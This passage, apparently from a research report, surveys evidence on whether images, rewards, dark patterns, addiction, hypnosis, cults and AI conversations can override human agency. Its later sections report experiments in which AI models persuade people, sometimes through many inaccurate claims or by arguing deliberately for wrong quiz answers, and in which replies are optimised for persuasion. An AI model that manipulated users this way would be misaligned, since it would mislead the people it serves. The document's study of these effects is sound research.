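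Robust training discourages a network from relying on details that a tiny change can reverse, so the features it does rely on are closer to those brains use. Guo and colleagues found that neurons in a monkey's visual system were about as sensitive to adversarial changes as robustly trained networks were. Yuan and colleagues trained a network directly to match a monkey's face-selective neurons. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, pictures altered with this network shifted the judgements of monkeys and people in the predicted direction, though the changes were easy to see.

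The same reasoning calls for caution about results that exist only inside a model. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a picture optimised against a model that predicts human brain activity. The model's predicted response in a face-selective area was about four times as strong for this picture as for a photograph of a face. No one has shown that the picture would have the same effect on a person, and some of the predicted effect may come from errors in the model.

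### Where people and networks part ways

Even robust networks are a limited guide to how people categorise images. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reported a test that compared four such networks in pairs. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two networks gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers, with ten people judging each picture.

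The networks matched people's choices 49 to 51 per cent of the time on pictures designed around the networks' own disagreements, which is no better than guessing. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85 to 87 per cent of the time. The networks did no better even when all ten people agreed. Another 17 robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with a given person 67 per cent of the time on average, while two people agreed 81 per cent of the time. More robust networks didn't agree with people noticeably more often.

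This doesn't contradict the strong effects found in 2023. Robust training shapes how a network responds to pictures very close to natural photographs, and the 2023 experiments used pictures fairly close to them. Further from natural photographs, people and networks can categorise pictures quite differently. Someone who searched there for a picture that would control people, and tested candidates only on a network, would often find one that worked only on the network.

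An earlier dispute concerned pictures that look like nonsense to people but that networks confidently label as objects. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to guess the labels. Across eight experiments with about 1,800 people, most participants did better than chance. When choosing between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's 74 per cent of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88 per cent of participants beat chance, and 81 per cent did so with pictures resembling television static.

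Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that beating chance was a very easy standard to meet. In the 48-label experiments, participants met it by agreeing with the machine on two of the 48 pictures. By this measure, about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing. On average, people agreed with the machine on only 10 per cent of the pictures, compared with 2 per cent for guessing.

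The critics then ran their own experiments. A network had labelled one picture, which contained a glowing orange curve, "volcano". When the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which might include such a curve, the curve was much less useful for choosing a label. In tests like this, participants agreed with the network 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8 per cent of the time. People were apparently using colours and shapes to rule out unlikely labels.

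The critics are right that the agreement was weak, though it wasn't zero. But even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the pictures misled anyone. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. Similarly, a participant can guess that a machine called a yellow blob a bagel without believing it is one or wanting to eat it.

### Pictures made for one viewer

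Reznik and colleagues say each person may have weaknesses of their own, which stay hidden because it is so hard to run a search against one individual. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began to investigate this. They generated ambiguous handwritten digits, such as one halfway between a 3 and a 7, and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people. For close to 80 per cent of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two digits the researchers intended.

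They then paired up 18 people in the laboratory. Each person judged 500 digits, and the researchers adjusted a separate network to predict that person's answers. For each pair, they used the two networks to generate new digits that the two partners should read differently. Compared with the original pictures, the tailored ones split the pair between the two intended digits about 3 percentage points more often. When a pair split, it split in the intended direction about 12 percentage points more often.

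A few hundred answers therefore provide usable information about how one person sees, which supports the idea that long observation would help an optimiser. But the gain was modest, and the researchers designed the digits to be ambiguous. Neither reading was wrong, so participants lost nothing by answering as the researchers intended.

### Flashing lights and hidden messages

The strongest effect of a picture on people came from a cartoon that nobody had optimised to produce it. On 16 December 1997, Japanese television broadcast an episode of *Pokémon* in which the screen flashed red and blue about twelve times a second for a few seconds. Nearly 700 viewers, mostly children, went to hospital, some with seizures. In susceptible people, flashing at such rates can make large numbers of neurons in the visual part of the brain fire together, and this activity can spread. Broadcasters responded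 by limiting flashing.

The animation harmed some viewers but didn't control what they did, and the great majority of the millions watching were unharmed. Animators caused this harm by accident, whereas deliberate searches haven't found a stimulus that overrides a person's agency, which suggests that such a stimulus may be harder to find.

Subliminal messages, by contrast, are supposed to steer people without disrupting them. Their reputation comes largely from James Vicary, a market researcher who announced in 1957 that flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, had raised sales. He later admitted that he had too little data to show anything.

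Controlled studies have found little or no such effect. In 1991 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested commercial audiotapes with inaudible messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem. They gave some people tapes with the wrong label. After about a month of daily listening, neither kind of tape had produced its promised benefit, but many people believed they had improved in whatever way the label said.

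Johan Karremans and colleagues got a more positive result in 2006, when they flashed the name of a soft drink too briefly for participants to notice. The flashes made participants more likely to choose that drink soon afterwards, but only if they were already thirsty. The message seems to have influenced how they satisfied an existing want.

### From seeing to doing

The table applies the report's four measures to the main findings.

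| Finding | Size | Share of people affected | Persistence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief glimpses (Elsayed and colleagues) | Small | Most did somewhat worse | Not tested | Which of two labels, weakly |
| Unlimited viewing (Veerabadran and colleagues) | 2 points above chance for the smallest changes | Averages can't show | Not tested | About 0.001 bits a choice |
| Robust networks (Gaziv and colleagues, people) | 49 points above chance | Averages can't show | Not tested | About 1 bit a picture |
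| Tailored digits (Wei and colleagues) | 12 points better at directing a split | Only 18 people tested | Not tested | Which of two digits, for each person |
| Control of neurons (Gaziv and colleagues, monkeys) | Beyond the natural range | Three monkeys | Not tested | High for about ten sites, unknown for behaviour |
| Flashing lights | Drastic | Very small | Usually brief | Almost none |
| Hidden name of a drink | Modest | Only thirsty people | Tested only soon afterwards | One brand |

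The largest gap in the evidence is whether the effects last, because each trial in the picture experiments ended with a single answer. Even the strongest effect on people would be far too unreliable to use several times in a row. A plan that needed five successive misperceptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, would work about 8 per cent of the time.

The participants also had nothing to lose by giving the answer an alteration was designed to produce. Researchers could begin to test resistance by paying people to name the original animal, or by making the designed answer lead to something the participants dislike.

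Changing what someone sees can change what they do. A driver who mistook a red light for a green one would drive on because it seemed safe, but would brake if a passenger shouted. An image altered to cause this mistake would deceive the driver without overriding their agency, though it could be just as deadly as an override.

A picture might also change how people feel. Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look more or less trustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues still listed this as an open question, and noted that a weak effect on each person could be reliable across a population. Since people already judge politicians by their faces, such a picture could influence how they vote, though they could still vote for someone whose face they distrusted.

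Even electrodes may steer an animal mainly by changing what it sees. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes using a model to choose where to stimulate monkeys' brains. The stimulation shifted the monkeys' choices in a visual task. To explore what such stimulation might look like to the subject, the researchers simulated it in the face-selective parts of their model while the model processed pictures of objects. In several cases, face-like features appeared on the object. Human patients have reported something similar during stimulation of the visual cortex, but a patient who sees a face on a ball can still decide whether to pick up the ball.

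## Rewards, hypnosis and closed groups as tests of lasting control

The picture experiments couldn't show whether an influence can keep controlling someone over time. In a better test, someone would try to influence the same people for an hour, a month or several years, preferably while those people have some reason not to comply.

### Steering choices with rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program, the adversary, that steered people by choosing when to reward them. Training it directly on people would have taken far too long, so they first trained a neural network to imitate people, using records of 484 people playing a simple game. The network learned to predict a player's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. The adversary then practised against the network and earned a point whenever the network made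 the choice the researchers wanted. Finally, the adversary played against 157 new people online.

Players repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. Each choice produced either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary decided in advance which squares would pay each time, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it couldn't reward one square more often than the other. Players still chose the adversary's target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had no preference.

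The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It placed them on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. For example, some players tended to try the other square, get nothing and go straight back to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they left it. This is co-option much like the prosecutor's scheme, because the players responded sensibly to evidence that the adversary had selected.

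The method depended on a good model of the player. When the researchers tested the adversary trained on human data against a standard learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only 55 per cent of the time. An adversary trained on that algorithm got the model imitating people to choose the target only 58 per cent of the time.

The second task allowed much less control. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, and the adversary could choose only the timing of the rare symbols. The adversary raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials.

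In the third task, people played ten rounds of an investment game. In each round they received 20 units of money and could give some to the adversary. The researchers tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. Another adversary, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap.

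A 70 per cent success rate is far above anything in the side-by-side picture experiments, but it is too low for a plan that needs many target choices in a row. If each choice were independent, ten in a row would happen about 3 per cent of the time. The players also had no objection to choosing the target square. If it had cost them a hundred dollars each time, they would surely have stopped.

George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, examined the first two tasks with a much smaller network, whose workings are easier to interpret. They argue that an adversary changes where people's preferences settle, instead of pushing people one choice at a time. In the two-square game, the settling point after unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these are log-odds, that is a rise from favouring one option about 44 per cent of the time to about 75 per cent.

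This looks like a small change of baseline, but it describes people's preferences under the adversary's own rewards, and ordinary rewards could teach them different ones. The effect also varied widely between people, and about 36 per cent resisted it. Earlier behaviour partly predicted who would resist, with a correlation of −0.60 between a person's settling point beforehand and their susceptibility.

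### Red rods and giant eggs

Some animals respond to simple stimuli without training. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes a robin that would attack a bare tuft of red feathers in its territory but ignore a complete stuffed young robin, which had no red breast. Researchers could make a male stickleback, a small fish, either fight a model or try to lead it to his nest by changing only whether the model's head pointed down or up.

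Some birds also respond to superstimuli. Gull chicks peck at a parent's bill to get food, and Tinbergen and Perdeck found that they peck even faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes (Ross-Smith, 2009, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*). *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* reports that adult gulls would rather sit on a gigantic cubical "egg" than on one of their own, and suggests that young rockfish attack a jellyfish's glowing lures for a similar reason.

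These are probably the closest natural examples of an override, since a stickleback apparently doesn't weigh reasons for and against fighting painted wax. But the experimenter can only trigger behaviour the animal already has, and no arrangement of red paint has produced anything new. Choosing between fighting and courtship gives the experimenter one bit of control.

An animal's response also depends on its internal state. According to Tinbergen, internal motivation and outside stimuli add up, and the animal responds when the total is high enough. Stimuli can also conflict. Gulls will try to sit on a red wooden egg because of its shape, but its colour makes them peck at it, so a gull may start to sit down, stop to peck and start again.

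Experience can remove the weakness altogether. Tinbergen reports that a male cichlid fish raised alone would court a silvery ball, whereas males raised among other fish never courted any model, however realistic. Ross-Smith found that gull chicks at first pecked at many different things but quickly adjusted with experience. Most of what people do at work or in shops depends on learning, so nobody is likely to find a simple shape that makes people sign a contract.

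Exaggerated signals don't always work, even on birds. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and researchers had thought the chicks' loud begging made the foster parents work harder. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* tested this by playing recordings of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows. The swallows didn't bring more food, and the males brought less.

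### Web pages that make refusal harder

Companies use *dark patterns*, designs that trick or pester users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested them in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They offered nearly 2,000 American adults a data-protection plan that would start free and later charge a monthly fee. One group could accept or decline. A second saw a mild dark pattern, which recommended accepting and made people who declined go through extra screens. A third saw an aggressive version, which added compulsory waiting and a confusingly worded question. Strahilevitz (2022) gives the results.

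| Version of the offer | Accepted, among people who finished | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

Judging from the two columns, roughly one in eight people in the aggressive group left before the end. Quitting was an effective way to resist. The aggressive design still more than tripled the acceptance rate, although most people in every group refused.

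The most worrying finding was that the plan's price made no noticeable difference once a dark pattern was in use. Someone weighing reasons should be less willing to pay a higher price. Perhaps many people just wanted to finish the survey and clicked whatever would get them through it, so they had a reason, but one that had little to do with the plan. The prices were also fairly modest. A fee of a thousand dollars a month would have been a much stronger test of whether people were still in control.

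Knowing what to protect helps a little. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* (2025), Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues built privacy settings for an imaginary video-streaming site and told some people to keep as much of their information private as they could. Several dark patterns still worked on people who understood this goal. Repeatedly asking people who had declined worked on its own. But when the site offered an option not to sell their data, a substantial minority chose it despite a dark pattern.

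Clicking "accept" takes a second, and the result usually lasts because it is hard to undo. The University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive* describes the US government's lawsuit accusing Amazon of deceptively enrolling millions of people in Prime and deliberately making cancellation complicated. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds. A complicated cancellation page reduces the recovery rate without changing anyone's mind. A customer may want to leave the whole time but pay for another six months because the right button is hard to find.

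### Addiction and small incentives

Addiction is a much harder case for the view that people reliably regain control, because it can last for decades and people continue even when it does terrible harm to them and their families. Drugs also reach the brain through the blood, so they affect it more directly than any picture does. If people keep some control even when addicted to drugs, a stimulus that works through the senses would probably be less able to remove that control.

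Most people who try addictive drugs don't become dependent on them, though tobacco is an exception. In 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues published two analyses of a large American survey. One estimated the chance that a user would ever become dependent, and the other estimated how many years it took for half of dependent people to stop meeting the criteria for dependence. The last column shows the average yearly recovery rate, which is $\ln 2$ divided by that number of years.

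| Drug | Users who ever become dependent | Years until half recover | Average recovery rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 68% | 26 | 0.03 |
| Alcohol | 23% | 14 | 0.05 |
| Cocaine | 21% | 5 | 0.14 |
| Cannabis | 9% | 6 | 0.12 |

These recovery rates are far lower than an eight-hour override would require. But "captured" has a weaker meaning here, because someone can be dependent on cigarettes for 26 years and still spend nearly all of that time working, cooking and bringing up children as they see fit. The addiction reliably brings them back to one activity, but they still plan how to do it.

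Surroundings also have a large effect. The sociologist Lee Robins studied American soldiers who had returned from Vietnam, where about one in five had become addicted to heroin or other opiates. About 5 per cent of the addicted men became addicted again in their first year back, and about 12 per cent relapsed at some point within three years. Heroin was harder to get at home, and the men had left behind the people and places they associated with it, along with the fear and boredom of the war.

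Trials of *contingency management*, which gives people small rewards for drug tests that show they haven't used, show that dependent people respond to incentives. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave the same treatment to 40 people dependent on cocaine but paid half of them in vouchers for clean tests. The first clean test earned $2.50 and later ones earned more, but a missed or positive test reset the payment to $2.50. The voucher group's longest unbroken abstinence averaged about 12 weeks, compared with 6 for the others. Three-quarters of the voucher group completed the 24-week programme, compared with 40 per cent of those without vouchers.

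So the craving didn't determine what these people did regardless of the consequences, as a perfect hand pattern would. But such incentives don't work on everyone. Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2009) offered employees of a large company up to $750 to quit smoking. About 15 per cent had quit by the main follow-up, compared with 5 per cent of those not offered money. Six months later the figures were 9 and 4 per cent. Most of the smokers who were offered money kept smoking, and many of them may have been trying to stop, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

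It may seem odd that a voucher worth a few dollars can succeed where the prospect of losing a job has failed. One explanation is that addicted people give less weight to delayed consequences. Psychologists often describe the present value $V$ of a reward $A$ that arrives after $D$ days as

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD},$$

where a larger $k$ means more impatience. Kris Kirby and colleagues (1999) estimated $k$ at about 0.025 for heroin users and 0.013 for other people. For the average heroin user, $50 in a month's time would then be worth about $29 today, compared with $36 for someone else. A voucher has the advantage of arriving soon after the test.

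This is a real impairment. Addicted people have less control, especially over anything whose rewards come slowly, and caring enough may not be sufficient for them to stop. But they still have some control, and an influencer could exploit their weakened control for years without ever overriding them completely.

Gambling is the nearest equivalent that works through the eyes and ears. Slot machine designers adjust the sounds, pace and near misses to keep people playing. Tran and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 1.4 per cent of adults worldwide gamble in a seriously harmful way, compared with about 16 per cent of those who play online casino or slot games. Some of that gap must come from heavy gamblers seeking out those games. Even so, gambling is the best everyday evidence that an optimised feed can hold a minority of its users for a long time, which it does by offering something they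 already want.

### Whether hypnosis makes people do dangerous things

Stage hypnotists seem to make people carry out any act the hypnotist names, which addiction can't do. In the 1930s and 1950s, researchers reported that hypnotised people would try to pick up rattlesnakes and throw acid at someone. These reports appeared to show that hypnosis could overcome self-preservation and conscience.

Martin Orne and Frederick Evans repeated the test more carefully in *Social Control in the Psychological Experiment* (1965). They asked volunteers to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their fingers, and throw acid at an assistant. Hidden precautions, including a sheet of glass in front of the snake, protected everyone. Five of the six hypnotised volunteers did what the hypnotist asked.

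The important group was another six people who were hard to hypnotise and had to pretend they were hypnotised. The hypnotist didn't know who was pretending. All six complied too, without being hypnotised. Some people who were neither hypnotised nor pretending also attempted the dangerous acts when the experimenter pressed them.

Afterwards, the volunteers generally said they had assumed, correctly, that responsible scientists in a university laboratory wouldn't let a snake bite them or acid blind an assistant. Their trust in the experimenters gave them a reason to obey, so they could have obeyed without anything overriding their judgement.

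If everybody who pretends to be hypnotised will pick up the snake, a hypnotised person doing so is no evidence of special control. A test of an optimised picture would have the same problem, so researchers would need a control group who saw an ordinary picture and heard the same request from the same person. The snake experiment doesn't rule out an effect of hypnosis, though. With only six people in a group, it would probably have missed a modest one, and the hypnotised volunteers may have complied for different reasons from the pretenders.

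Hypnosis isn't especially persistent either. In a 1998 study, Amanda Barnier and Kevin McConkey tested whether people would post them a card every day. People given the suggestion under hypnosis did this no more reliably than people who were simply asked, although some hypnotised people said they felt compelled. Ordinary cooperation was enough to carry out a plan with many steps.

Hypnosis also relies on the subject understanding the words and agreeing to follow along. A sceptic in the discussion of "Trojan Sky" argued that the hypnotist therefore hasn't bypassed anyone's agency. People have decided to be less critical for a while, in a setting they chose. A picture that controlled an unwilling viewer would have to work without that consent.

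### Prisoners of the Korean War

During the Korean War, Chinese captors indoctrinated prisoners without their consent. They separated American officers from their men, withheld encouraging letters, and made prisoners attend long political lectures, discuss them in groups and criticise themselves in writing. Some prisoners broadcast propaganda or signed false confessions. The word "brainwashing" had recently entered American newspapers, and many people concluded that the Chinese had found a way to remake a person's mind.

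The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners in 1953, concluded that the captors had been fairly good at getting cooperation and poor at changing beliefs. A US Army study classified about 15 per cent of returning prisoners as persistent collaborators and 5 per cent as active resisters. The other 80 per cent had mostly done as little as they could get away with. Prisoners were cold, hungry and frightened, and a man might sign a petition to get medicine or a letter from home. This is coercion and bribery, and both work by giving the prisoner reasons to comply.

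When the war ended, about 4,400 American prisoners went home and 21 chose to stay with their captors. That is about 0.5 per cent, after up to three years of captivity. Some of the 21 had informed on other prisoners and had reason to fear punishment in America. Most of them later left China.

For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through "thought reform" in China. Most of the Westerners had been in prison. Interrogators had kept some of them in chains and without sleep until they confessed, while cellmates denounced them day and night. Many came to half believe their confessions. After their release, most were confused for months and then returned to something close to their earlier views, though a few remained sympathetic to their captors.

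Lifton took the danger seriously, and his account is more disturbing than you would expect from the small number of lasting converts. Some prisoners lost confidence in their own memories while their surroundings were totally controlled. But the effect depended on imprisonment, and most people gradually recovered their own judgement once they could sleep, eat and talk to friends.

### Who joined the Unification Church

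Groups that recruit adults in free countries can't hold them by force. In the 1970s the Unification Church, founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon, became notorious for inviting young people to residential workshops, after which some never returned to their old lives. Parents accused the church of brainwashing their children.

The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the church for several years and published her results in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She traced what happened to about a thousand people who attended its workshops near London in 1979. Around 90 per cent had no further involvement. About 8 per cent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 per cent were still members two years later. In an American study published in 1980, Mark Galanter followed 104 workshop guests, nine of whom joined.

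The guests had already accepted an invitation to spend days with the church, so a random group would presumably have been harder to convert. If the workshops could override guests' agency, far more guests should have joined. Barker also found that people who seemed especially vulnerable often didn't join or left quickly, although she had expected the most suggestible guests to join.

At least half of those who stayed beyond the first week left within two years, generally without anyone rescuing them. If members left at a constant rate, that rate was at least 0.35 a year, which gives an average membership of under three years.

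### Why isolation makes an influence last

A group can lower its members' recovery rate without any unusual power over the mind. Suppose a member has a serious doubt once a month. If she lives among friends who aren't members, perhaps one doubt in four leads her to leave, and she stays for four months on average. If she hears only from other members, who have an answer to every doubt, perhaps only one in fifty leads her to leave. She then stays for about four years on average, though she doubts just as often.

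Constant exposure affects both rates. Lectures, singing and shared meals give the message more chances to take hold and leave people less time alone to question it. Someone who attends a weekly meeting has six days to recover before the next one, while someone living in a camp or commune may have only an hour.

This explains why so many of these influences weaken when people move. Once the member goes home, her doubts again have a one in four chance of changing what she does. Leaving also weakened the influence on many of Lifton's prisoners and Robins's soldiers, although the soldiers had been using a drug and nobody had been trying to convert them. A social media feed, however addictive, isolates people less than a commune does, because the user can read a friend's complaint about the feed on the same phone.

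An AI companion that someone talked to all day might fall between the two. It could be available whenever the person had doubts, which no recruiter can be, but it couldn't stop relatives from visiting.

### Whether a member has been overridden

The psychologist Margaret Singer argued that groups like the Unification Church could use a planned programme of deception, dependence and group pressure to take away members' capacity to choose. She testified to this in several American court cases. Many sociologists of religion disagreed, and in 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report from a task force she had led, saying the report lacked scientific rigour. From 1990, some American courts refused to hear such testimony.

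The opposing view is that members have acquired unusual aims and pursue them in the normal way. They organise sales trips, argue with their parents and work out how to recruit strangers, all of which require judgement. Barker's figures support this view where joining is concerned. But a member who can't leave may behave for years just like one who doesn't want to.

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought his colleagues had abandoned the idea of brainwashing too soon. He argued in the 1990s that they were wrongly using it to explain why people join, when it explains why a small number of committed members find leaving almost unbearable. This is a claim about the recovery rate, so Barker's high dropout rate doesn't refute it. It might apply only to the few people who were still there after ten years.

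Former members disagree about whether they were brainwashed. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left such groups voluntarily, and 67 per cent said they were wiser for the experience. Only 9 per cent said they had been duped or brainwashed. People whom "deprogrammers" had removed by force were much more likely to describe themselves as brainwashed, but the deprogrammers had told them so. The accounts of those who left voluntarily aren't conclusive either, since these people were probably the least affected.

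Jonestown is the hardest case for the view that members of closed groups just have unusual aims. More than 900 members of Jim Jones's Peoples Temple died at the settlement in Guyana in 1978, most of them from poison. Many of the deaths were murder, since about a third of the dead were children, who can't have chosen to die, and armed guards surrounded the adults. But some adults seem to have taken the poison willingly, after years of isolation and rehearsals. By then they believed that soldiers were coming to torture their families. That belief gave them a reason to take the poison, and a radio and an honest visitor might have changed it. Their case is closer to deception under isolation than to an override of agency.

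The test from the chapter on autonomy, whether a person would act differently for a good enough reason, is hard to apply to a closed group because few outside reasons reach its members. A member may ignore her mother's letters because she has lost the ability to consider them, or because someone has persuaded her that her mother is lying. She may also stay because she has no money, no job and nowhere to live. If she left within a month of getting a bank account and a room in another town, it would be hard to argue that the group had overridden her agency. If she stayed, we would still need to find out whether she could explain what would make her leave.

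## How far argument and conversation move people

Most attempts to influence people, such as leaflets, adverts and conversations, are much milder than a prison camp or a commune. Researchers can measure their effects by choosing at random who receives them. Anyone who claims that a stimulus could override people's agency needs to know how much influence these ordinary methods already have.

### What election campaigns achieve

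Contact from campaigns seems to change almost nobody's vote in American general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on contact such as mail, phone calls and canvassing, and estimated an average effect of zero. They ran nine more experiments with an organisation that canvasses door to door, and the average effect was again zero. Rival campaigns can't have cancelled out the effects, because they didn't know which voters the researchers had assigned to receive a visit.

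This is probably because voters have already heard the arguments by election day and most follow their party. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. They also changed some minds when they contacted voters many months early, but this effect faded before election day.

Television adverts are little more persuasive. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, showed 2016 presidential adverts to 34,000 people during the campaign. On average, an advert changed people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed their voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

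The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and for praise, and in closely fought states and elsewhere. This is good evidence that no large, easily identified group is highly susceptible, though the small average could still include large effects on a few scattered individuals.

Online adverts may not add much either. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports an experiment with about 63,000 users, in which researchers removed political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. It found no detectable effect on turnout or on what people thought of the candidates. Parties had aimed most of the presidential adverts at their own supporters, so there were fewer people to persuade.

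Campaigns also optimise their adverts by testing several and running the best. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed tests of 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. The average advert in the 2020 presidential race moved voting intention by 0.8 points straight after viewing, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between adverts. If adverts' effects follow a bell curve and a campaign can measure them perfectly, the best of 10 would move voting intention by about 1.3 points and the best of 1,000 by about 1.8. The returns from testing more existing adverts therefore diminish quickly. Repeatedly improving the best ones might produce larger effects.

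### What a conversation with AI adds

An AI system can answer each objection as it comes up, which an advert can't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a statement on the issue from 0 to 100. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved people's opinions by 9.4 points on average. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

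The researchers also tried to optimise the conversations. They trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at every turn. This is a direct search for persuasive stimuli, guided by human responses. The method added 2.3 points for openly available models, but only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained extensively.

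Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points, and personalising the conversation added less than one. The researchers used only people's stated opinions and facts such as their age and politics, so they didn't test what years of observation could add. Still, the result fits the guess in *Levels of superpersuasion* that very fine tailoring wouldn't help much.

Conversations were most persuasive when they contained many factual claims. The researchers estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. In those conditions, about 30 per cent of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent across all conditions. The falsehoods may have been a by-product, because telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

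Much of the large gap between these effects and the zero effect of campaign contact comes from the setting. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI with a human advocate in the same survey, which asked whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a video of a human advocate, lasting a minute or less, raised it by 13.5. So even a short video can have a large effect when people are taking a paid survey about a single policy and give their opinion straight afterwards.

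Opinions of well-known candidates are harder to change. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which likely Trump voters talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris. The voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

### Champions, canvassers and a pound to give away

In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026, AI changed people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders did. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI moved them 4.6 points further, even though the debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and earned more if they did well. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human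 persuaders was higher than AI's average.

AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made only about 12 and merely tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. This supports Shieber's doubt that vigilance reliably separates truth from falsehood.

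The researchers also tested whether AI could get people to act. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence. Giving away 21 pence is a real action, but the sum is so small that people had little reason to resist.

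Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers asked participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect on a new donation was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

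The effect doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of the effect of talking to one model remained after a month. At that rate, only about 0.01 per cent would remain after ten months, but about 15 per cent remained in the later experiments. The two sets of experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough. Perhaps most people return to their old opinion within weeks while a few keep the new one.

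### Wrong answers and hidden aims

Political questions rarely have a correct answer, so these experiments can't show how well people resist a persuader who is wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for being right. Most of them had a partner, either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human partners earned money for persuading them. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be unhelpful.

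Participants chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5 per cent of the time when the partner was Claude, and 59.9 per cent when the partner was human. When that answer was wrong, they followed Claude 46 per cent of the time and humans 35 per cent. People working alone got 70 per cent of the questions right, but those Claude was trying to mislead got only 55 per cent right. If Claude never accidentally pushed anyone towards the right answer, it caused people to get wrong about one in five of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

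Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human partners and lost about one point of that lead with each question, mostly because people stopped following it towards wrong answers. People who had remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became less likely to follow it later. Their overall rate of following it fell from 73 to 61 per cent. Human partners had no such decline. In this case, resisting once made people more likely to resist again, which would hinder a long-term attempt to influence them.

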